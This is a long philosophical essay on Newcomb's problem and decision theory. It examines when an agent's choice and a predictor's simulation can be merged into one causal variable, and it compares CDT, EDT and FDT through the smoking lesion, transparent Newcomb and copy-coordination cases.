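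A two-boxer may be able to make the case without treating a decision as an intervention. Schwarz treats "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses, works out what each act is worth under each, and weights the results by the agent's confidence in each hypothesis. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both. In a later post, Schwarz says Stern convinced him that things are not so easy. Even if the method works, each hypothesis brings in a split state, in which the agent takes both boxes when the predictor has filled the opaque one, or takes one box when the predictor has left the opaque one empty. The dominance argument needs these states whether or not a decision is an intervention.

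### What the formalism leaves to its user

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that a modeler has to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it, because the variables and equations alone do not determine what it means to set a variable. The paper uses a twin prisoner's dilemma in which both players' policies come from the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working program. Intervening on one player's policy could mean changing the compiled program on her machine, which leaves her twin's unchanged, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both. An agent defects if she thinks of her decision in the first way and cooperates if she thinks of it in the second.

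The online post *Decision theory* makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. The modeler can treat the act as what the agent chooses, in which case she takes both boxes. Or the modeler can treat the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between what she senses and what she does, as what she chooses, and let them affect both her act and outside events.

In our model of Newcomb's problem, we can compare these options as experiments. Suppose a researcher studies many deterministic agents, some with one-boxing code and some with two-boxing code, and the predictor simulates each perfectly.

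| What the researcher sets at random | Act with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing; she only observes | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| The code, before the prediction | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| Both outputs, to the same value | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| The agent's output only | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on all of these results but disagree about which experiment shows an agent what her decision will achieve. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment like the last one as a way to estimate the probabilities that CDT needs, provided that the predictor cannot foresee which act the researcher will assign. They know of no such experiment for the logical interventions that FDT needs. The merged model allows one, because a researcher with access to both machines could set both outputs, though the agent could not.

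Excluding the split settings does not assume that one-boxing is right. If the predictor put $500 in the opaque box instead of $1,000,000, two-boxing would be the better choice in the merged model, because with matching outputs it would yield $1,000 and one-boxing would yield $500. The exclusion does assume that the agent should compare only outcomes in which the runs match. A two-boxer rejects that assumption, so using the merged model to persuade her is circular, even though the argument does not have one-boxing as a premise.

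The detailed model has separate variables for the agent's output and the simulation's output. It allows interventions that set one output alone as well as interventions that set both to the same value, so one-boxers and two-boxers can both state their arguments in it. Only one-boxers can do so in the merged model. This is a good reason to hold the debate in the detailed model, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is right. Even if the model has a separate variable for the agent's output, her decision may not set that variable alone. The equations give the consequences of setting one output or both, and the modeler has to decide which of these counts as making a choice.

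## What distinguishes a second run of the algorithm from a mere correlate of the choice?

A one-boxer who treats the agent's output and the simulation's output as one variable has to explain why she doesn't also merge the choice with other things that correlate with it. Many things correlate with a person's choices without being runs of that person's algorithm. If a perfect match were enough to justify merging two variables, she could merge a choice with anything that matched it perfectly, and she would reject some of the results.

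### Merging smoking with cancer

Brian Skyrms's 1980 smoking lesion problem is the usual example of a mere correlate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. CDT and FDT advise her to smoke, and standard EDT advises her to refrain.

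Yudkowsky and Soares credit Allan Gibbard and William Harper with the insight that new labels turn a probability model of Newcomb's problem into a model of this one. "Two-box" becomes "smoke", the agent's predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer and an empty box becomes death. The merged model survives the relabeling too. To see this, remove the 1% exceptions, so that the lesion settles everything. Let L be 1 if the agent has the lesion, F be 1 if she smokes, C be 1 if she gets cancer, and V be her payoff in dollars:

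F := L
C := L
V := 1,000,000 × (1 − C) + 1,000 × F

Now put F and C in one cluster. Translate "smokes and has cancer" as N = 1 and "refrains and stays healthy" as N = 0, and leave healthy smokers and sick abstainers without a translation. The high-level model is:

N := L
V := 1,000,000 × (1 − N) + 1,000 × N

Setting N to 0 yields $1,000,000 and setting it to 1 yields $1,000, so the agent should refrain. The $999,000 difference is the same as the one that favored one-boxing.

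The theory of abstraction does not rule out this map, because the map is partial in the same way as before, no causal path leaves the cluster and comes back, and the two models agree under every intervention on the lesion or on the whole cluster. An analyst who recorded only the pairs that some value of L produces would arrive at this map without thinking about smoking.

The merged model even leads to worse decisions than EDT. If the agent learns that she has the lesion, and we again allow for rare exceptions, an evidential decision theorist smokes, because refraining would tell her nothing more about her health. Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" extends this to an agent who merely notices her craving. In the merged model, her knowledge makes no difference. Setting N to 0 replaces the equation N := L, so refraining brings good health even if she knows she has the lesion.

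FDT avoids this problem because its graph does not connect the decision function to the cancer. Someone who merges variables cannot appeal to such a graph, so she needs another reason to merge in one case and not the other, preferably one that a two-boxer can check.

### Changing the agent's incentives

Suppose someone offers the agent $2,000 to refrain. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, the lesion works through the agent's desires, so she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Either way, $2,000 is enough to make her refrain. The offer doesn't change her arteries, so if she has the lesion, she refrains and gets cancer anyway. This is one of the pairs that the map left out, and it occurs without anyone intervening on her smoking or her cancer.

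The merged model is no longer a valid abstraction. The offer is upstream of the cluster, as the advertisements were upstream of the votes. Once both models include a variable for the offer, setting it can produce a state of the unmerged model that has no translation in the merged one, so the agreement condition fails. An analyst could keep the merger only by refusing to consider changes in what people pay the agent, and such changes are easy to make.

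We can make similar changes in Newcomb's problem. Let D be the description of the boxes and let *f* give the output of code K on that description:

A := *f*(K, D)
S := *f*(K, D)

Suppose that anyone who takes the transparent box must pay $1,000 instead of receiving it. Every agent who prefers more money then takes only the opaque box, even if she follows CDT. The simulation does the same if the predictor gives it the new description. If the transparent box instead holds $2,000,000, the agent and the simulation both take two boxes.

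| Change made in advance | Agent's act | What the other variable does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the transparent box costs $1,000 | One-boxes | The simulation one-boxes |
| The transparent box holds $2,000,000 | Two-boxes | The simulation two-boxes |
| Refraining from smoking earns $2,000 | Refrains | Cancer still follows the lesion |
| Smoking earns $2,000 | Smokes | Cancer still follows the lesion |

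This suggests a limit on merging, which we can call the changed-incentives test. We change the agent's incentives before either variable takes its value and see whether the two still match. If they don't, they do not belong in a single two-valued variable. The test requires only ordinary interventions, such as changing a sum of money. We don't have to suppose that a function has a different output from its actual one, or decide in advance whether the agent controls one run or two.

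Observing the response to one change is not enough to distinguish a second run of the algorithm from a correlate. Suppose a tobacco tax pays for a treatment that prevents cancer. Raising the tax reduces both smoking and cancer, even though cancer is not a run of the smoker's algorithm. A tax that paid for roads instead would reduce only smoking. Similarly, a stranger would respond to $2,000,000 much as the agent does, but we could distinguish the stranger from a simulation of the agent by offering something that only the agent wants. A faithful simulation will match the agent through all such changes, as long as it receives the same description.

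The changed-incentives test also assumes that the act is a choice. If the lesion moved the agent's hand to the cigarette whatever anyone offered her, smoking and cancer would match under every offer, but she would have nothing to decide. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly requires an agent to be, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. That definition separates agents from other things, whereas the test compares an agent's choice with a second variable.

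Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They object that the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and that if everyone like her followed EDT, none of them would smoke and the correlation would disappear. These are fair objections to using the problem to refute EDT, but they matter less here, because any two effects of a common cause would show that merging variables needs a limit.

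### Shared inputs and separate faults

A variable that passes the test depends on the same inputs as the agent's choice, and in the same way, which is much more than a statistical correlation. But a two-boxer already believes this about the simulation. In her model, K and D are common causes of A and S, so both outputs change when either cause does.

Suppose two clerks in different cities work out the same tax bill from the same printed table. Whenever the government revises the table, both bills change and still match. But if one clerk makes a mistake, the other's bill is still correct. We can sensibly ask what would happen if only one clerk wrote down a different figure, and revising the table any number of times could not show otherwise. Similarly, the test never changes one run alone, so it cannot show that one-run interventions are illegitimate.

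Yudkowsky and Soares describe a contrast with the same strength and weakness. A CDT agent eagerly accepts a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the prediction, because it makes a full box much more likely. She turns down a binding commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads, because it does nothing for her health. They conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions. A two-boxer can agree but add that the difference matters only before the prediction.

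Timing also limits the changed-incentives test. If someone replaces the $1,000 with an invoice after the predictor has left, the agent responds but yesterday's simulation does not. The test concerns changes that reach both runs, but the simulation is already over when the agent chooses.

FDT makes a stronger claim than the test can support. Soares and Levinstein say that implementations of one function have identical results "even counterfactually", for logical reasons. The test supports this for hypothetical cases in which the code or the description is different, but it doesn't cover the disputed case, in which only the agent's output is different. A one-boxer can therefore use the test to decide which variables not to merge, but a two-boxer can accept that two variables pass it and still not merge them.

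### Predictors who go by nationality

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that a predictor can do well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how the agent has acted in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favorite color and that he will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are like this and that FDT would treat their success as mere correlation. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

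These predictors fail the changed-incentives test. If the $1,000 is replaced with a bill he would have to pay, an English agent will leave the transparent box alone, but the predictor will still predict "two-box" because the agent is still English. A prediction based on past conduct or on the effect of green paint also fails the test, unless the predictor revises it in light of the bill. So merging does not support one-boxing here, and the agent should treat the prediction as fixed.

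Several readers who defended FDT in the comments accepted this result. MacAskill had anticipated this reply and answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is true of the evidential case. But as one commenter pointed out, an Englishman who knows both his nationality and that the predictor never fills the box for the English has no evidential reason to one-box either, because one-boxing would not raise his chance of finding the million. The nationality example is therefore a weaker objection to FDT than it first appears, although EDT and FDT can still lead to different choices when vaguer cues leave the agent unsure what the predictor expected.

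MacAskill also argues that FDT makes a sharp distinction between cases that don't differ sharply. In his example, a physical condition tends to cause both one-boxing and a full box. If the condition fills the box directly, FDT recommends two-boxing. If a person checks for the condition and fills the box when she finds it, MacAskill presumes that FDT recommends one-boxing, and he asks why her involvement should matter so much. Under the changed-incentives test, it doesn't matter, because she looks only at the condition. With or without her, new incentives change the agent's act but not the box's contents.

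His second example is harder. He imagines making the condition gradually more complicated until it becomes a full predictor, and finds it implausible that some tiny physical change along the way should switch the right choice. Defenders reply that any choice between two options can switch abruptly. Someone comparing two hotels will change her mind at a certain price, even if the price rises a penny at a time. This explains a sudden change of act, but she is nearly indifferent between the hotels at that point. Merging the variables causes a sharper jump. The model has either one variable or two, so the advantage goes straight from $1,000 for two-boxing to $999,000 for one-boxing.

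Bomb, MacAskill's most vivid objection to FDT, does not apply to merging in the same way. In this case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, because the predictor's simulation of the agent chose Right, and a note from the predictor says so. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends Left because an agent whose algorithm outputs "Left" would almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill finds it absurd to burn to death to save $100. Defenders answer that we should judge the policy by its results before anyone sees the note. In Bomb, however, the simulation's output determines what the agent sees, which can affect her choice. This causal path connects the two outputs through a variable outside the cluster, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so an analyst cannot merge them.

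### Which algorithm is a machine running?

MacAskill's deeper worry about FDT is that no fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, it computes the same sums in a different notation. Which algorithm it runs seems to depend on how we interpret its display. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates an agent, whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

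In Newcomb's problem, though, the payoff determines how to interpret the simulation's display. Suppose the simulation shows "two" whenever the agent would take one box, and the predictor, who knows this, fills the opaque box when she reads "two". Because "two" leads her to fill the box, it should count as S = 1. An analyst who chose the opposite reading would pair the agent's one-boxing with the display that leads the predictor to leave the box empty. The analyst's map would then translate only pairs that never occur without an intervention. With no intervention, the detailed model would end up in a state that the map doesn't translate, and the agreement condition would fail.

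Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, argues that whether a language model simulates a coin toss depends partly on interpretation. By his definition, a system simulates something *for an observer* if the observer's causal model of that thing is an abstraction of the system, under the observer's translation of the system's states. One observer might read the word "Heads" as the coin landing heads, and another could translate it differently, so simulation is relative to the observer, as MacAskill would expect. But once the translation is fixed, the simulation can still fail. A model that produces "Heads" 51% of the time does not exactly simulate a fair coin for someone who reads the words in the ordinary way. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's translation is the one that counts, because she acts on it.

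The two calculators differ only in a symbol. For more complicated systems, Geiger and colleagues propose that a system runs a given algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of the system after a "translation", which is a reversible redescription of the system in new variables. In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. A second circuit checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, so no component records whether the second pair matches. We can still recover that fact, because the second pair matches exactly when the check on the first pair and the final answer agree. With this new variable, the second circuit also implements the first circuit's algorithm, although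 setting the variable means rewriting several of the second circuit's mechanisms at once.

What counts as running an algorithm depends on which redescriptions the definition permits. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that under loose definitions, almost any physical object runs almost any program. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for neural networks. If redescriptions can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

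Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem goes further. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the one that isn't repeated. The researchers swapped internal values between sentences and checked whether each model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a powerful enough redescription of those values, the answers matched the predictions in 100% of test cases, even for models with random weights that could not do the task. With linear redescriptions, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

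A random network can pass because it still contains the sentence in scrambled form, and the redescription does the remaining computation. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a photograph of the two boxes contains the description D. Someone who knows the agent's code could use the photograph to work out what she will do. With an unrestricted map, we could say that the photograph "implements" her decision, even though the map would be computing it.

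This objection has less force against merging than against a general theory of computation. The agent cares about variables that affect her payoff. A photograph in a drawer does not fill any boxes. If someone uses it to fill the opaque box just when the agent would one-box, that person or their computer has to work out what the agent would choose. That calculation takes place in the world and not just in an analyst's mapping. A clever mapping also cannot justify merging smoking and cancer. The cancer does not change when someone offers the agent $2,000, so nothing calculated from the cancer alone can change either.

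MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, so that supposing a different output would absurdly mean supposing a different economy. The changed-incentives test also handles this case. The economy will not respond when a bill replaces the $1,000 unless someone gives it a description of the boxes as input, so a map that fits its past behavior to the agent's past choices would fail the next time the incentives change.

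Geiger and colleagues keep their permissive definition of implementation because we can use even a strange redescription to control a system, but they deny that every implementation explains what the system does. A good explanation should predict behavior on new inputs. If a child solves a task about pairs of faces by comparing the two pairs, she should also be able to solve it with pairs of arrows. The proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't establish that a map will work on new inputs. It shows only that a suitable map exists, and they describe that map as extreme overfitting. The maps they trained did work on held-out sentences, but these were of the same kind as the training sentences.

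Merging also requires less than a theory of implementation does. To use the two-valued variable, the analyst needs to compare only the outputs of the two processes and doesn't have to show that they go through the same steps. The triviality result doesn't affect that comparison, because it keeps a network's inputs and outputs fixed and redescribes only what happens between them. If the predictor used a different algorithm but still matched the agent's answer under every change of incentives, the case for merging would be almost as strong. This fits FDT's original emphasis on functions.

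### A pragmatic version of FDT

A pragmatic version of FDT from 2026 replaces a definition of sameness of algorithm with the methods programmers already use to compare programs. The agent starts with the act CDT recommends, then looks for processes that match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs. For each candidate, she works out which choice would be best if choosing it also set the matching process's output, and weights the result by her confidence in the match. If the weighted result beats CDT's act, she adopts that choice. Otherwise she keeps CDT's act.

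The foreign calculator is not a problem, because adding or removing a minus sign is a simple relabeling. The US economy is excluded because nobody has found a match there that an agent could profit from. Nationality and the smoking lesion are also excluded, and in those cases the agent follows CDT. To check a match, the agent can feed both processes many different inputs and try to make them diverge, which generalizes the changed-incentives test. If a predictor claims a good record, randomised trials can reveal whether she is tracking decisions or something like a gene.

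This is a sensible way to find second runs, and it shows that people can apply FDT without a complete theory of computation. It is also very sensitive to small probabilities. With Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the match is real and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so an agent should one-box if she is more than 0.1% confident in the match. Her choice therefore depends heavily on how strictly she screens the candidates.

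The method also assumes that choosing an output sets the matching process as well, which a two-boxer rejects. The pragmatic version does not match the agent's decision with a gene because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision, but the same objection applies to yesterday's simulation, which nobody has seen change because of today's decision.

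## What if the runs differ in input, chance or accuracy?

In the cases so far, the agent's run and the predictor's simulation have different outputs only if someone interferes or the hardware fails. In many versions of Newcomb's problem, they can also differ because the predictor makes mistakes, the two runs receive different inputs, or the agent acts at random. The two-valued variable M is defined only when the outputs match, so it then has no value for some states that occur without any intervention. The agreement condition fails, and an analyst who still wants to merge something has to look for a different variable.

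### A predictor who is right 99% of the time

An imperfect predictor doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose that the simulation is perfect but the predictor misreads its answer 1% of the time. Let P be the prediction she acts on, and let E be 1 if she reads the answer correctly and 0 if she reads the opposite. With the two outputs merged, the model is:

M := K
P := M if E = 1, and 1 − M if E = 0
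B := 1,000,000 × P
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − M)

The agent's output and the simulation's still match whenever nobody intervenes, so M always has a value. The error comes later, between the simulation's answer and the box. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise give the predictor's accuracy a separate variable in their network for the problem.

| | Predictor reads correctly (99%) | Predictor misreads (1%) | Expected payoff |
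|---|---|---|---|
| Set M to 1 (one-box) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Set M to 0 (two-box) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

All four original payoffs are possible again, including the two that merging removed when the predictor was perfect. But neither act dominates the other, because the columns now represent the predictor's accuracy instead of the prediction. In this model, an agent who changes her act while holding the prediction fixed has to suppose that the predictor's accuracy changes too. A two-boxer will still object that her act sets A, not M.

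If the predictor predicts correctly with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *q* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). One-boxing is worth more when *q* is above 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. This threshold is barely better than a coin toss because the prize is a thousand times the sure amount.

Now suppose the predictor reads every answer correctly but sometimes loads the wrong file and simulates a stranger. This error occurs before the simulation produces its output, so the agent's output follows her own code while the simulation's follows the stranger's, and the two can differ without any intervention. An analyst who merged them into one variable M would conclude that setting M to 1 always fills the box, even though the agent's decision can't change which file the predictor loaded.

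The analyst can merge the outputs only when the predictor loaded the right file. Otherwise, the agent's choice doesn't affect the simulation, whatever the stranger would choose. The gains and losses are the same as in the pragmatic version of FDT, so one-boxing is better overall if *c*, the probability of the right file, is above 0.1%.

The thresholds of 0.1% and 50.05% agree if strangers are equally likely to one-box and two-box. A predictor who loads the right file 0.1% of the time then gets half of the remaining cases right by luck, so she is 50.05% accurate. If she loads the right file 98% of the time, she is 99% accurate, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000.

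A predictor's accuracy can be misleading if most people choose alike. If 99% of people one-box, a predictor who expects everyone to one-box is right 99% of the time without simulating anybody. Her *c* is zero, so merging gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor of this kind, who bases predictions on nationality.

A fault during the simulation can belong with either type of error. If a stray particle flips the answer just before it appears on the screen, the analyst can merge the agent's output with the answer before the flip and treat the flip like a misreading. If the particle strikes early in the calculation, the computer may never hold the right answer. If so, there is nothing to merge with the agent's output, just as when the predictor loads the wrong file.

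Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence between act and prediction but doesn't eliminate it. This could mean that a matching run exists but its result may get garbled, or that there may be no matching run. Because each error here has its own variable, the analyst doesn't need a measure of approximate abstraction, such as those of Beckers and colleagues or the "abstraction error" in Schooltink and Zennaro's *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024).

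### An agent who sees the box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to one-box *on seeing it full*. The simulation therefore always receives the input "full", while the agent may see a full or empty box.

Her code now has to provide an act for each sight. A function from observations to acts is called a policy, and there are four of them here, so K has four values. Let K(full) be the act that her code gives for a full box, and K(B) the act it gives for whatever is actually in the box:

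S := K(full)
B := 1,000,000 × S
A := K(B)
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − A)

The last column of the table shows the expected payoff if the predictor misreads the simulation 1% of the time.

| Act if full, act if empty | Box if the predictor is perfect | Agent's act | Payoff | Expected payoff at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, one-box | Full | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box, two-box | Full | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
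| Two-box, one-box | Empty | One-box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-box, two-box | Empty | Two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 |

In the third row, the simulation two-boxes and the agent one-boxes because they run the same code on different inputs. Neither run contains an error, but a variable that requires matching outputs has no value in this case.

Merging the outputs would also create the causal loop mentioned earlier, which most of the theory rules out. Schooltink and Zennaro require the graph of clusters to be free of loops, and Beckers and colleagues consider only models without them. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and gives rules for working out the effects of interventions when the clusters form a loop but the detailed variables do not. A conclusion counts as valid only if it holds in every detailed graph that fits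 the clusters.

Their rules would let an analyst draw arrows from M to the box and back again. But the rules concern graphs, and they don't supply an equation for a two-valued M. The natural attempt is:

M := K(B)
B := 1,000,000 × M

If the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box and two-boxes on seeing an empty one, these equations have two solutions, one with a full box and one with an empty box. If she does the reverse, the equations have no solution, because a full box leads to two-boxing, which leads to an empty box, and an empty box leads to one-boxing, which leads to a full box. The detailed model has exactly one solution for every policy, so the merged equations leave out something the detailed model contains.

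MacDermott and colleagues find the same trouble in versions of the story where the predictor forecasts the act itself. An agent who one-boxes only when the million is missing will falsify any forecast she is shown. One proposed response is to ban such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let predictions depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her decision, which removes the loop whatever her policy.

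An analyst can avoid the loop in merging in the same way. Let Q1 be the policy in the agent's head when she looks at the boxes, and Q2 the policy in the predictor's copy. Each equals K unless someone tampers with it. The analyst merges these two into a single variable Q and leaves the outputs separate:

Q := K
S := Q(full)
B := 1,000,000 × S
A := Q(B)

The policy, Q, affects the box and the act, but neither affects Q. The outputs may differ, as in the third row of the table. If the agent can set Q and the predictor is 99% accurate, her best policy is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty.

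But suppose she is already looking at the million. *Operationalizing FDT*, an online post, points out that this can't happen in ordinary CDT, because an agent can't have observed the effects of an act she is still considering. When she sets a policy, however, the contents of the box are an effect of what she sets, and she can already see them. If she keeps that observation when she compares policies, two-boxing gives her $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so she takes both boxes. If she sets it aside and evaluates the policies as she would have beforehand, she one-boxes. The post takes the second approach, known as updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that choosing a policy while still conditioning on observations "will not have the desired effect".

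Merging policies therefore removes the loop but does not establish that the agent should leave the $1,000. Schwarz objects to that further conclusion because the agent can see the million, which is irrelevant under FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes on seeing the million will almost always find the box empty, and that even CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves in advance to one-box. This is good evidence about which policy earns more, but a two-boxer can accept it and still ask why an agent who sees a full box should act on that policy.

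Policies are also the right thing to merge in simpler cases where the runs have different inputs. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms marked 1 and 2. Each must press a red or a green button, and they win a shared prize only if they press different colors. Merging their outputs makes them press the same color and lose, whereas merging their policies lets them win by following the rule "red in room 1, green in room 2".

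The programmer Wei Dai revised his updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, to choose a mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011) describes the revised procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before using its input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping. It then finds the best mapping and returns the output that mapping gives for the input received.

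### Three copies and a button

*Operationalizing FDT* also describes a problem in which the copies might do better by acting at random. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. All the copies want to maximize this single payoff.

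If the analyst merges the three outputs into one variable, pressing yields $997 and not pressing yields nothing. A CDT agent doesn't press, because she knows that the other two copies will act alike. If both press, the $1,000 is won without her press, and if neither does, her press can't win it. Either way, pressing costs her $1. She would press if she thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the others would, because her press would then win the prize. The states in which the copies differ give CDT its only reason to press here, whereas in Newcomb's problem they support two-boxing.

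The post adds a variation in which pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. The CDT agent still refuses to press. Her press changes the outcome only if she presses alone, which never happens with deterministic copies in identical circumstances. The post concedes that FDT also considers logical impossibilities, but argues that these are more reasonable to consider than a copy pressing alone.

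A reader's comment on the post lowers the prize to $5 and lets the copies randomise. If the number of presses is zero, one, two or three, the payoff is then $0, −$1, $3 or $2. With one merged output, the most the copies can earn is $2, when all three press. Now let each copy press with probability *p*, using its own independent source of randomness. The expected payoff in dollars is the prize times the chance of at least two presses, minus the expected cost:

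5 × (3*p*² − 2*p*³) − 3*p*

This is highest, at about $2.16, when *p* is about 0.887. The gain comes from the 27% of cases in which exactly two copies press, which saves the cost of a third press. With the original prize of $1,000, randomising adds less than a tenth of a cent.

At the best value of *p*, the copies' outputs differ 30% of the time, so the analyst can't merge them. If each copy has a setting for how likely it is to press, she can merge the three probabilities instead. Their random draws must also be independent. If all three copies use the same random number, they all press or all refrain, and the average payoff is 2*p* dollars, which is at most $2.

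MacDermott and colleagues treat a random policy as a deterministic one that observes a source of randomness before acting. On this view, each copy sees a random number between 0 and 1 and presses if it is below 0.887. Merging the probabilities is then another case of merging policies when the inputs differ. The copies would do even better with more informative inputs. For example, if they woke up in numbered rooms, they could follow the rule "press in rooms 1 and 2 only" and earn $3 every time.

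The commenter who proposed the $5 prize also argued that the best probability of pressing is unstable, because a copy who knew that the others were using it would do better never to press. Another reader found an arithmetic error in this argument, and once it is corrected, she does equally well whether or not she presses. Her press affects the prize only if exactly one of the other two copies presses, which has a 20% chance. Pressing therefore adds 20% of $5 to her expected winnings, which equals the $1 it costs.

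This is an instance of a general result. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that when interchangeable players share one payoff and no small change to their common strategy would improve it, no player can gain by changing her own strategy alone. An online post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proves something similar for a single agent who may face the same situation several times without remembering it. If she weights each situation she might be in proportionally to how often she expects to be in it, the best overall policy is always consistent with CDT.

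A CDT agent will accept the best probability if the other copies already use it, but she will also accept two worse ones. If the others never press, she won't either, and they all earn nothing. If the others press with a probability of about 0.113, she is content to do the same, although this loses 16 cents on average. An agent who sets a merged probability compares all the values and picks the best.

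In Newcomb's problem, merging the agent's computation with the simulation in the same way gives her no reason to randomise. If the agent and the simulation each independently one-box with probability *p*, the expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1.

### Choosing what to merge

In each case, the analyst can merge only variables that still match when nobody intervenes, so she has to look for them upstream of the point where different inputs, random numbers or copying errors enter.

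| Why act and prediction, or the copies' acts, can differ | What can be merged | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor misreads a perfect simulation | The two outputs | The prediction |
| The predictor may have copied the wrong code | The two outputs, but only if the copy is right | Both outputs if the copy is wrong |
| The runs receive different inputs | The policies | The outputs |
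| The runs use independent random numbers | The probabilities of each act | The outputs |

Merging the policies requires the same two justifications as merging the outputs. Someone with access to both machines could still give the agent one policy and the predictor's copy another. In transparent Newcomb there are 16 possible pairs of policies, and the merged variable Q leaves out the 12 in which the two policies differ.

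Moving upstream also changes what the agent supposedly chooses, from a single act to a policy, which is closer to her code. Two-boxers already agree that it is better to have one-boxing code when the predictor makes the copy. They are less likely to agree that an agent standing in front of the boxes is choosing a policy and not just deciding which boxes to take.

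## Can the same verdicts be reached without merging the runs?

Merging the runs favors one-boxing because an intervention on the merged variable changes the prediction along with the act. A one-boxer can get the same effect with separate outputs if her decision sets something they both depend on, such as the value of a mathematical function, her character or her rule for making decisions. If she doesn't know which of the two runs she is, she can also justify one-boxing with ordinary CDT, setting only one output. In all of these models the outputs can still differ, so she doesn't have to rule out the settings where they do.

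### A variable for the function's value

FDT's own graph adds a function-value node. Let F be the value of the agent's decision function in the problem she faces, with 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. In the notation of the earlier models:

A := F
S := F
B := 1,000,000 × S
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − A)

The agent sets F, and both outputs follow. Setting F to 1 yields $1,000,000 and setting it to 0 yields $1,000, as with the two-valued merged variable. Unlike that variable, this model can also represent hardware faults. If each run has an independent 1% chance of departing from F, all four combinations of outputs can occur. Setting F to 1 then yields $990,010 on average, and setting it to 0 yields $10,990. The model can also represent an intervention on only one run. If F is 1 and a technician sets A to 0, the simulation's output stays at 1 and the agent gains an extra $1,000, as a two-boxer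 would expect.

These are the equations of the detailed model with F in place of K, the code that the predictor copied. K represents a physical fact, and an engineer could have installed different code, but F represents a mathematical fact, so supposing that it has a different value is a counterpossible, a supposition that could not be true.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant that seems to avoid this. The agent asks what would happen if she used each of a list of other decision functions, then imitates the best one. They object that the predictor has modeled her actual function, which is not on the list. For the prediction to match her act, she has to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the candidate, and that supposition is again impossible. This objection works only if the imagined change comes after the prediction. If it comes before, the predictor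 would have modeled the other function, which is possible. But the agent then has to imagine a different past, which a two-boxer will not allow.

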